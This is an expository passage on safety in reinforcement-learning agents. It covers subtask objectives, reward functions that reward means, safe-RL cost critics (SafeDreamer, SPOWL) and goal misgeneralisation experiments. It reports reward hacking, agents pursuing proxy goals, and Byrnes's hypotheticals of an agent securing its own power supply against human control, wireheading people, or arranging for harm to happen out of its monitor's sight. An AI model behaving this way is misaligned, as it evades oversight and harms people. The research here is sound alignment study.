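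Nobody has built a full version of OaK, so the evidence about it comes from small experiments on parts of the design. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports his explanation that OaK needs networks that keep learning reliably, while current ones tend to forget old knowledge or lose the ability to learn. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that no agent yet learns a model and plans with it, but MuZero and TD-MPC2 both do this. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent does so with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

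### Where the conflict enters

Suppose the robot is three squares from the study doorway. A wet patch, two squares wide and two deep, lies in between, and each step onto a wet square carries a penalty of 1. The robot can cross the patch in three steps, two of them wet, or walk around it in seven dry steps.

Researchers have often given agents subtasks that reward only reaching a place quickly, for example with −1 for every step. Such an agent learns to cross the wet patch because only the main task penalizes getting wet. The subtask's value function could be perfectly accurate and still lead to a different route from the main one, so this is a conflict of objectives.

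Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose subtasks that keep the original rewards and add a bonus at the end. If the option stops after k steps in state sₖ, its score is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹[rₖ + z(sₖ)]

The r's are the rewards of the main task. The stopping value z is

z(s) = v(s) + (b − w)x(s)

Here v is the main value function, a weighted sum of features; x is the feature the subtask is about; and w is that feature's current weight in v. The bonus weight b is one of the highest values that w takes over time. If the doorway is worth 3 to the main task now but is sometimes worth 4, the option trains with a stopping value of 4.

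With γ = 0.9, the two routes score as follows:

| Route | −1 per step | Real rewards, b = 4 | Real rewards, b = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the wet patch | −2.71 | −1.9 + 0.81 × 4 = 1.34 | 8.63 |
| Around it | −5.22 | 0.53 × 4 = 2.13 | 6.91 |

The reward-respecting subtask produces an option that goes around the patch if the bonus weight is moderate. If the weight is above about 6.8, reaching the doorway early is worth more than staying dry, so the option crosses the patch.

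Without the bonus, the subtask would be almost the same as the main task, so its option would add little. The bonus prepares the agent for times when the doorway matters more than it does now. Some disagreement between the subtask and the main task is therefore deliberate, though the design limits it.

### What the gridworld experiments found

Sutton and colleagues first tested the idea in a grid of 72 squares that form two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the second room gives a reward of 1, and each step into a field between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best route goes around the field and has a discounted return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

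The agent wandered at random for 50,000 steps while it learned models of the four single moves and of one option for reaching the hallway. A planner then used these models to improve the main value function. The planner found the best policy much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single moves alone. Adding the shortest-path option instead made it slower than single moves alone, perhaps because it had to check an extra option that was rarely worth using.

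The learned option also showed the remaining disagreement. It trained while the main value function was still zero everywhere, so with a bonus weight of 1, stopping in the hallway was worth as much as reaching the goal. From squares in the second room near the hallway, the option led the agent back to the hallway instead of on to the goal.

The researchers then varied the bonus weight. At a weight of 10, the option sometimes took shortcuts through the costly field but still made planning faster. At 100, it took the shortest path. At 0.1, planning was quickest at the start and then slowed, presumably because the option mostly repeated what the main policy would do.

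A larger test had four rooms, and each move went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. The planner received four options of one kind as well as the single moves.

| Kind of option | How the agent learns it | Speed of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting | Real rewards plus a bonus for stopping in a hallway | Fastest |
| Shortest-path | −1 per step until it reaches a hallway | Second |
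| Eigenoption | Artificial rewards derived from the layout of the rooms | Third |
| Option-critic | Real rewards only, with no subtasks | Slowest |

The option-critic result shows that using the real rewards is not enough. Its options worked well along the usual route to the goal but often looked random elsewhere, and the planner needed good values everywhere. Planning with single moves alone eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value than any of the four. Sutton and colleagues put little weight on this result because several of the estimates were higher than any policy could achieve.

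These experiments measured how efficiently the agent planned, and they provide little evidence about harm. In the two-room grid, the planner found the best policy even with the shortest-path option, so the bad subtask wasted computation without changing the final behaviour.

### Why subtasks do not get a vote

The bad subtask did no lasting damage because the planner compares options with the main value function alone. It updates the value of a state s by

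v(s) ← max [r(s, o) + γᵏv(s′)]

The maximum is over the available options o, including single moves, which count as one-step options. For each option, the model predicts r(s, o), the real reward collected during the option, and s′, the state where the option ends after k steps. The equation does not include the subtask's own value function or its stopping bonus.

In the doorway example, the main value function scores the wet route at −1.9 + 0.729 × 3 = 0.29 and the dry route at 0.478 × 3 = 1.43, so the planner picks the dry route no matter how strongly a subtask favours the wet one. Subtask values affect which options the planner can choose from, but not how it ranks them. This differs sharply from agents that add up the values of learners that each assume they will control future actions.

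The safeguard fails if every available option is harmful, because the planner picks the highest-scoring option even when all the scores are bad. Sutton and colleagues always let their planner choose single moves as well as options, so it could build its own route around a bad option. In a large world, however, options are supposed to avoid the need to plan move by move. An agent that considered only its options would pick the least harmful one and could miss a safe course of action that no option contained.

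Planning can also fail because a model is wrong. If the model of the wet route has not learned the route's penalty, the planner scores that route at 0.729 × 3 = 2.19 and chooses it. In the two-room experiment, planning became nearly optimal once the models had trained for about 20,000 steps, and less accurate models led to slower planning and worse policies. A robot that tries the wet route can correct its model, but if its model of an option is too pessimistic, it may never try that option. In a full OaK agent, models could also become outdated because the options would keep changing while the agent learned to predict them. The experiments avoided this by completing each step of the process before starting the next.

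How long the planner commits to its choice also matters. In the grid tests, the agent chose again at every square, so it could abandon an option as soon as something else looked better. An agent that let each option run until its own stopping rule applied would follow the subtask's policy for every action in between.

The Alberta Plan includes an "option keyboard", a proposed part of OaK that might bring voting back. It lets the agent combine several options like notes in a chord. In one version that Sutton and colleagues describe, each option pursues its own feature and the chord is a fixed blend of them. If one option passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a blend of their movements might hit it. In the other version, the chord defines a new subtask, with the usual rewards and a stopping value that adds up the chosen features. The agent then learns one option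 for this combined goal, trading the features off against each other.

### When the reward function pays for the means

The main value function evaluates reliably only if it estimates the right reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that an agent can perform as badly as possible if its reward function even slightly rewards a means to an end. This result concerns reward functions, not value functions.

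The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step and it can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The designers want the agent to maximize its average reward per step.

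Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 20. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, because the agent spends about 100 of them trying to leave the common state. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 1 for the intermediate state instead of −1.

| Policy | True average reward | Average under the mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving to the goal | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

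An agent that maximises the mistaken reward stays in the intermediate state for ever. No policy has a lower true reward.

Marklund and colleagues define the confusion of means with ends as a reward function of the form

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of confusion. Multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent ends up with the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the example with M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a β of about 6% is sufficient. With M = 100 and ε = 0.001, it takes only about 1%.

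The example is so sensitive because the agent cannot visit the highly rewarded state often, and because another state has a high value and is easy to occupy but gives much less than the average reward. The paper suggests that these two features would also cause trouble in more complicated environments, but it proves the theorem only for this example.

A reward function learned from human choices can treat a means as an end. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may only care about her health. Standard methods assume that people compare only the rewards visible in two short clips of behaviour, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people account for the future perfectly and compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant. In their example with ε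 = 0.01, this reward function produces the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

Real agents have shown similar behaviour. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned partly from human preferences. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This fits the theory, although a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V.

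A reward-respecting subtask also assigns value to a means to an end, but the agent counts the bonus only once, when the option stops, and only while training that option. The option's model leaves out the bonus, so the planner cannot gain by collecting it repeatedly. If designers instead added 0.5 to the main reward for every step in the doorway, standing there forever would be worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The robot could get only 3 by going on, so it would stay. Any design that adds subtask values to the main reward carries the same risk, for instance one that rewards a high-level controller for each subtask it completes.

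Errors in rewards also last longer than errors in values. If the main value function overrates the doorway, the robot can correct it by going there. But if the reward function rewards reaching the doorway, the robot gets the reward it predicted, and more experience only confirms the mistake. Designers who want to reward progress can use a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. It adds reward for each rise in the estimated worth of the agent's state and subtracts reward for each fall, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth.

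### Subtasks that nothing can complete

Some planners use a network to propose target states and then try to reach them. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the agent cannot reach the proposed targets. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes proposing unreachable targets as a common failure and a safety risk.

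In one grid game, the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster, while avoiding lava. Some of the targets the agent proposed could never occur, such as a picture of the game with no player in it. Others were real states that the agent could no longer reach. For example, the agent cannot drop the sword, so after picking it up, the agent can never return to a state without it. About 3% of the proposals from an agent called Skipper were impossible states, and about 5% were real but unreachable.

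A few bad proposals can have a large effect, because planners favour overrated targets just as they favour overrated plans. With γ = 0.9, a reachable state that is two steps away and worth 4 scores 3.24. An unreachable state that appears to be five steps away and worth 10 scores 5.90, so the agent pursues it and ends up somewhere else. LEAP, an agent that plans a whole chain of targets, is more vulnerable because one unreachable target makes the chain fail. If each target had an independent 8% chance of being unreachable, about 34% of five-target chains would contain at least one.

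These errors are estimate disagreements, but more ordinary training may not correct them. Agents of this kind usually learn to estimate the distance to a target by training on states they have reached, so they never see an example of an impossible target.

Zhao and colleagues therefore add an evaluator that estimates D(s, g), the number of steps from state s to target g:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The estimate is zero when the agent reaches the target and infinite if the game ends first. For an unreachable target, each update adds another step and nothing lowers the estimate, so it keeps growing. Half of the evaluator's training targets come from the same game, a quarter from other games on the same map, and a quarter from the network that proposes targets. The last two groups include the unreachable states that normal training leaves out.

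Skipper and LEAP were trained on 50 maps and tested on new ones. With the evaluator, both agents chose unreachable targets less often and performed better. The evaluator also helped Dyna, an older kind of agent that trains its value function on imagined steps, by rejecting steps that could not happen. It checks only whether the agent can reach a target, so it would not reject a harmful target that is easy to reach.

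An OaK agent would avoid part of this problem because the model of an option predicts where the option actually stops. If a subtask's goal were impossible, the model would learn that its option does not end in a useful state. But the models in the gridworld experiments predict the average of the possible end states, which may not be a real state. If an option ends at the left door half the time and at the right door otherwise, the predicted state has the robot half at each. This is harmless when the value function is a weighted sum of features, because the value of the average is then the average of the values. A neural network does not guarantee this, and could give the impossible state a higher value than either door.

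## Separate value functions for reward and for safety

Some designers give the agent a second value function that estimates future harm, so that it can reject plans that are feasible but harmful. The agent receives a reward for progress on its task and a separate cost for events such as collisions, and it trains one value function on each. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extends DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, in this way.

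The two critics can favour different actions even when both are accurate, so the agent needs an arbitration rule. Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping

the average of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ b

where the c's are the costs at each step and b is a limit set by the designers.

### Penalty weights and hard limits

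The agent can score each plan as its reward minus a penalty of λ times its cost. Suppose plan A has a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 3, while plan B has a reward of 6 and no cost.

| Plan | Reward | Cost | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 2 | With a hard limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | Excluded |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Allowed |

With a weight of 1 the agent chooses plan A, and with a weight of 2 it chooses plan B. The choice switches at λ = 4/3, where 10 − 3λ = 6. As long as the weight stays fixed, a large enough reward can outweigh any harm. If plan A's reward were 100, the agent would choose it even with a weight of 30.

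A hard limit on cost excludes plan A no matter how large its reward is, but costs below the limit don't affect the agent's choice. With a limit of 2, the agent would prefer a plan with a reward of 6.1 and a cost of 1.9 to plan B, which has almost as much reward and is completely safe.

A limit on the total cost of an episode also makes the right choice depend on the past. If the limit is 3, the agent can use plan A once and must then avoid all further costs. Sauté, a method by Aivar Sootla and colleagues, adds the remaining allowance to the state. One value function can then cover the choices both before and after plan A, much as Pitis merged goals with different discount factors by letting the reward depend on the past.

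### How SafeDreamer chooses a plan

SafeDreamer's world model turns camera images into a compact state and predicts how that state will change. From each predicted state, it also predicts the image, the reward and the cost. The basic version then plans as follows:

1. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and simulates each one in the world model.
2. It adds up the predicted costs of each sequence and scales the total to the length of a whole episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a cost of 0.03 over 15 steps becomes 2.
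3. If enough sequences have a scaled cost below the limit, it discards the others and ranks the remaining ones by reward. If too few do, it ignores reward and ranks all the sequences by lowest cost.
4. It repeats the search around the best sequences, as TD-MPC2 does, and after six rounds carries out the first action of the result.

The third step changes which objective controls the agent. The agent ignores reward when most plans look dangerous, but once enough plans look safe, cost has no further influence on its choice.

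This basic version does not use the cost critic. Huang and colleagues based the limit on the predicted costs of the simulated steps to avoid the critic's errors, so the limit does not cover harm after the fifteenth step. A second version adds the critic, whose estimates extend beyond those steps. It keeps the limit but ranks the remaining plans by reward minus a penalty for long-term cost. In a task with many obstacles, this version behaved more cautiously than the basic one.

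A third version works like ordinary Dreamer, with no planning before it acts, but trains its actor with both critics and a penalty for cost.

The cost limit for tasks with camera images is 2, although the aim is no collisions. The learned cost estimates are slightly above zero even in completely safe states, so a limit of zero might make the planner reject every plan. The third version sometimes worked with a limit of zero but needed more data.

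### How the penalty weight changes during training

Designers rarely know in advance which weight will keep the cost under the limit, so the agent adjusts the weight as it learns. The basic rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (cost − limit))

The weight rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose the agent chooses plan A or plan B once per episode, with a limit of 1, a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of 1.3. This weight is below 4/3, so the agent chooses plan A. Plan A's cost of 3 exceeds the limit by 2, which raises the weight to 1.5. The agent then chooses plan B twice, which lowers the weight to 1.4 and then to 1.3, and the cycle repeats.

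The average cost over the cycle is (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1, exactly the limit, but the agent exceeds the limit in every third episode. A smaller step size would make the weight vary less, but the agent would still have to choose plan A a third of the time for the weight to stay near 4/3. Meeting the limit only on average may be acceptable if the cost measures tyre wear, but it is a poor rule if the cost measures injuries to people.

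Delay can make the oscillation worse. A policy needs many updates to respond to a new weight, and the weight keeps rising in the meantime. By the time the agent has become cautious, the weight may be much higher than necessary and take a long time to fall.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) credits a method called PID Lagrangian with solving oscillation near the limit. The method borrows from the controllers in thermostats and engines. It sets the weight from the present excess, the accumulated past excess and any recent rise in cost, so it can react before a large excess builds up. SafeDreamer's second version uses this method and caps the weight at 0.1.

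### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach places, push a box or press buttons. The robot incurs a cost when it touches an obstacle or enters a hazardous area. A robot that never moves usually incurs no cost, so a low cost means little unless the robot also earns reward.

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five of these tasks with camera images, with five training runs per task. After two million steps, the version with a trained actor earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model and a cost penalty, but incurred 94.3% less cost. In two of the tasks, SafeDreamer earned as much reward as DreamerV3, which ignores cost, while its own cost stayed near zero.

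No version was best at everything. Planning before each action earned more reward when obstacles moved, perhaps because the planner could respond to them immediately. The trained actor was better at pushing a box, where it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push quickly. The planning versions struggled to find this trick.

SafeDreamer gave up more reward for safety on some tasks than on others. In a car-racing game where the cost counted steps with a skidding wheel, DreamerV3 scored 775 with a cost of 580, while SafeDreamer scored 763, less than 2% lower, with a cost of 0.04. On a simulated Formula One track, SafeDreamer lowered the cost from 56.4 to 0.43 but earned about 21% less reward.

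### Newer agents

Latyshev and colleagues built an agent called SPOWL on TD-MPC2 and compared it with SafeDreamer on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The agents received distance measurements and readings from the robot's own body instead of camera images. Each entry gives the reward, then the cost, after five million steps.

| Robot and task | TD-MPC2, which ignores cost | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
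| Point robot, reaching goals | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| Same, with more obstacles | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| Car, reaching goals | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| Robot dog, reaching goals | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |
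| Ant robot, reaching goals | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 |

SafeDreamer usually had a low cost here, but in several tasks it achieved almost nothing. The ant result is weak evidence about its method because SafeDreamer's program needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and many of the ant's episodes ended sooner. Huang and colleagues had reported much better results on two of these tasks when the agent did not use camera images. They had changed the measurements to make learning easier and calculated costs from reconstructed observations, which may explain part of the difference.

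SPOWL replaces the fixed limit with a comparison to the agent's policy. Its planner keeps a plan only if the plan's predicted reward is at least as high, and its predicted cost at least as low, as the average for plans the policy proposes. If the averages are 6 for reward and 1 for cost, a plan with a reward of 7 and a cost of 0.9 passes, while one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1.2 fails. The agent then uses both critics to compare the plan's first action with the policy's action, and takes the policy's action if either critic rates the planned one worse.

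Comparing a plan's predicted cost with the average for the policy's plans avoids the need to choose a fixed limit. Latyshev and colleagues tested fixed limits between 1 and 25 on long-term cost. An untrained policy is dangerous, so the cost critic correctly predicts high costs at first. With a low limit, almost no plan passed, and the agent learned little until the estimates fell. Higher limits allowed many more violations. However, the comparison offers little protection while the policy is still unsafe. If the policy's plans have an average cost of 5, a plan with a cost of 4.9 passes.

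*PIGDreamer* (2025) gives the agent extra information during training that its sensors will not provide later. On a task where a car has to reach goals, it reports a reward of 14.5 and a cost of 4.2, with a cost limit of 2. Constrained Policy Optimization, which has no world model, earned a reward of 23.2 with a cost of 28.2, but its limit was 25. On the button task, *PIGDreamer*'s agent had a cost of 12.5, about six times its limit.

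Other researchers have taken the idea beyond small simulated robots. The driving agent in *VLM-SAFE* (2025) learns from recorded data with a world model that predicts both reward and safety. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to robot policies that take images and written instructions as input and practise inside a model that generates video. Training combines separate estimates of reward and cost with an adjustable penalty. These agents have different inputs, tasks and limits, so their results cannot be ranked together. Among the agents that Latyshev and colleagues compared directly, SPOWL best combined high reward with low cost.

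### When the cost estimate is too low

All these arbitration rules act on predicted costs. Suppose the agent predicts that plan A will cost 1 when it will really cost 3. With a penalty weight of 2, plan A scores 8 and beats plan B's 6. A hard cost limit of 2 also allows plan A. In both cases the agent chooses the dangerous plan even though it gives safety the correct priority. Preventing this would take a penalty weight above 4, and no weight would be high enough if the predicted cost were zero.

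Searching through more plans makes this mistake more likely, just as it favours plans with overestimated values. Suppose the cost limit is 2 and the planner samples 100 dangerous shortcuts, each with a real cost of 3 and more reward than any safe plan. If the errors in the predicted costs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, each shortcut has only a 2.3% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but there is about a 90% chance that at least one will and that the planner will rank it first. In practice, similar plans tend to have similar errors, which lowers the 90% figure. SafeDreamer also averages several of the best plans, so one misjudged plan may not decide the action. However, each new round samples around the previous round's best plans, which can lead the search further into a region where the costs are underestimated.

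Soft actor-critic takes the lower of two value estimates to guard against overestimating rewards, but doing the same for costs is dangerous. When Latyshev and colleagues trained cost critics on the lowest of several estimates, the agent underestimated costs and committed dangerous violations. Using the highest estimate made the agent overestimate costs and perform worse, so they used the average.

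An agent that underestimates how dangerous an action is can correct the estimate through experience, but only by having an accident. This is harmless in a simulator, but a robot working near people would need to get the estimate right before its first accident.

Adjusting the penalty weight may not help either. In SafeDreamer's second version, the weight depends on the costs the agent has incurred, so it rises after an accident. In the third version, it depends on predicted costs. If the real cost is 3, the limit is 2 and the prediction is 1, the weight falls when it should rise. *PIGDreamer* reports a real cost far above the intended limit on the button task, although incomplete training could also explain this.

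### Evidence from unfamiliar situations

The published tests mostly show how these agents handle new arrangements of familiar dangers. In SafeDreamer's driving test, the car reached its destination in all ten trials with an average safety cost of 2.2, compared with 14.1 for a method that included safety in the reward. It learned to stop when traffic ahead was dense and continue when the road cleared. The other vehicles' positions changed between trials, but the road was the one used in training. The car-racing game is a somewhat harder test because it generates a different track for each episode. SafeDreamer's cost there was nearly zero, but the tracks all came from the same generator and the danger was always skidding.

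Agents may underestimate danger when they have little experience of it. Latyshev and colleagues found that predictions of immediate cost were too low early in training because the training data contained far more safe steps than unsafe ones. Huang and colleagues suspected the same imbalance in SafeDreamer, where giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost model could lower the agent's cost. When they stopped training the world model to reconstruct images, the cost did not fall, presumably because the model no longer represented obstacles well enough to predict collisions.

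These results suggest that a cost model can easily miss a danger that is rare in its data or poorly represented in its world model. A more informative test would add a new kind of hazard after training and compare the predicted costs with the real ones. Uncertainty estimates might help the agent recognise such a hazard. LAMBDA, which accounts for uncertainty in its world model, had much higher costs than SafeDreamer, but that comparison used familiar tasks, so it does not show which agent would cope better with a new hazard.

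### LeCun's fixed costs and trainable critic

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a more ambitious use of costs. Its agent learns a world model mostly by observation and plans actions to minimise its "energy", a number that measures its discomfort. The energy is the sum of an intrinsic cost and the output of a trainable critic. The intrinsic cost is a fixed module that scores the present state, with high scores for states such as pain, hunger or danger and low scores for pleasant ones. The critic predicts future intrinsic costs from the agent's memories of past states and what followed them.

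The intrinsic cost is therefore a reward function with the sign reversed, and the critic is its value function. SafeDreamer keeps reward and cost apart, while LeCun's agent combines all its drives in one number. His agent also has a "configurator" that can adjust the intrinsic cost "to drive different behavior at different times". An agent that foresaw these adjustments might have a reason to interfere with its future drives, like the cleaning robot whose weights swap at night. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists training the critic and the configurator among the details still to be worked out.

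In LeCun's paper, designers use the fixed module to define the agent's basic nature, including drives such as empathy. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that nobody knows what to put in it. Some of the suggested drives would work against human control. For example, an agent that dislikes having a low battery and suspects that people may not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Byrnes expects an agent with both selfish and social drives to be torn between them, as people are, and sees no strong reason to expect the social drives to win.

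Byrnes also doubts that the social drives would work. The paper describes them in only a few phrases, so he guesses at a method. People could rate video frames for whether the humans in them are happy or are praising the agent. A network would learn to predict the ratings, and the designers would then freeze that network inside the fixed module. Such an agent might give its highest rating to a room full of people who are strapped to beds, kept on morphine, and thanking the agent for continuing to supply it.

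The frozen network would then have to rate scenes unlike any in its training, and the critic would have to predict ratings for equally unfamiliar plans. The agent would make both problems worse by searching for whatever scores well. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent enjoys films of happy people, starts to make its own, and discovers that certain strange textures produce extremely high ratings.

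Experience could correct the critic, but the frozen network's mistakes would persist, like any other error in a reward function. SafeDreamer does not have this problem in simulation because the simulator records every collision correctly.

One possible remedy is to penalise unfamiliar plans, much as PL-MPC penalises states on which its critics disagree. Byrnes thinks this has some promise but warns that the simplest versions would stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

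### Replies to Byrnes

One reader pointed out that LeCun's fixed module would receive the world model's internal representation instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the module's task easier, but argued that it would make the ratings harder to produce. People would have to rate a representation that includes how the agent is thinking about a scene, and they may not be able to interpret it. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its representation could change while the module stays the same.

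Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the representation into text, and slowing the world model's learning enough for people and the other modules to keep up. This would make the fixed module more reliable, but the agent would adapt more slowly to new situations. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a forum post responding to Byrnes, proposes further changes to LeCun's design, in which H-JEPA is the layered world model that predicts at several levels of detail.

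Another objection was that freezing a module does not protect its inputs. An agent with a strong built-in dislike of causing harm could still carry out a harmful plan by arranging for the harm to happen out of its sight, so that the fixed module never detected it.

LeCun has said publicly that alignment will be manageable and easier than many people claim, though he added that this is speculation until somebody has a design for human-level AI. Byrnes thinks this uncertainty is a reason to work on the fixed module first. If researchers solve everything else before they know what to put in that module, they could end up knowing how to build a capable agent that has no concern for people.

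## Game and maze agents that learned more than one goal from one reward

Byrnes predicted that if two things always occur together in training, an agent can come to value both, even though only one earns the reward. Researchers have tested this by training agents while the two things occur together and then separating the two things.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the reward only during training. Such an agent still avoids obstacles and finds its way, but it heads for something that no longer earns reward, whereas an agent that has lost its skills in a new place gets stuck or wanders about.

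### Coins, cheese and keys

The researchers adapted games from Procgen, the suite of generated levels on which Filos and colleagues tested Muesli. They typically trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with PPO, an algorithm that trains an actor and a critic. The agents did not learn an explicit world model and had no planner.

| Game | What earned reward | What went with it in training | Change at test time | What the agent did |
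|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | The right-hand end of the level | Coin anywhere | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | Its colour and its shape | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases |
| Keys and chests | Opening a chest with a key | Collecting keys | Twice as many keys as chests, instead of half as many | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

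In the last game, keys never earned reward. Chests were plentiful in training, so an agent that collected every key and opened chests along the way did well. At test time, half the keys were useless, and fetching those only delayed the reward. The agent sometimes spent the rest of a level trying to reach the picture of its own keys displayed in a corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues test whether behaviour is goal-directed by comparing two explanations, either that the agent is heading for some goal or that it reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. In a simple grid, the method gave the first explanation a probability of 0.9999 when a path led to the goal's old position, but only about 0.07 when the path was mostly random. The researchers generated these paths by rule, without training an agent. Each possible goal was a single square, so the method was not designed to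 detect an agent with two goals.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more random placement helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, a replication by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins evenly over the last 20% of the level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. In the maze, by contrast, the agent kept using location as a guide until Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within quite a large region at the top right.

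Even the CoinRun agents trained only with coins at the end of the level missed fewer of the moved coins than they would have if the coins had been invisible. This might be a sign of a second, weaker goal. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests a simpler explanation for its own standard agent's 3.63% advantage, which is that the agent may just have been good at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

### The actor and the critic learned different cues

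PPO's actor chooses the actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that turn out better than the critic forecast. Suppose the coin is worth 10, γ is 0.999 as in these experiments, and the critic's forecasts are correct. Three steps from the coin, the forecast is 9.98. A step to the right leads to a state worth 9.99, or 9.98 after discounting, which matches the forecast. A step to the left leads to a state worth 9.97, or about 9.96 after discounting, which is 0.02 below the forecast.

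The same comparison favours moving right wherever the path is clear, so an actor that keeps moving right can do as well as one that looks for the coin. The level ends at the coin, which touches the end wall, so the actor never experiences what lies beyond the wall during training.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no clear difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the value highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

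The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's value peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas an actor that pursued what the critic valued would have stopped there or turned back. One reward for collecting coins had produced a critic that responded to the wall and an actor that moved right.

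This is good evidence that the two parts generalise differently, but weaker evidence that they have rival goals. The area beyond the wall looked unlike anything in training, so the critic's lower values there may only reflect unfamiliarity. By the strict definition, the critic's high value for the wall is also an error about the coin reward. More training could correct this error only if some levels had the coin elsewhere.

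The disagreement also did not affect the agent's behavior in the test, because a trained PPO agent acts from its policy alone. If the agent kept learning, the drop in value beyond the wall would make the actor less likely to go through. In TD-MPC2, where the critic helps score every plan, a similar disagreement could affect the agent's choices immediately.

### A maze agent drawn to cheese and to a corner

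Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so somebody who always guessed "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. According to the model, the agent was less likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was

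- far from the top right corner,
- many steps from the decision square, or
- far from the decision square in a straight line.

The straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that only tries to reach the cheese quickly, because the agent has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. Among 13 other networks, trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the effect of straight-line distance was absent in three and reversed in one, though each of these results came from only about 550 mazes.

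The network processes an image as a stack of grids called channels. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 in which high values tracked the cheese's location.

They tested these channels by replacing their numbers with numbers from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the first replacement should have changed nothing, so they seem to carry mainly that position, along with some other information.

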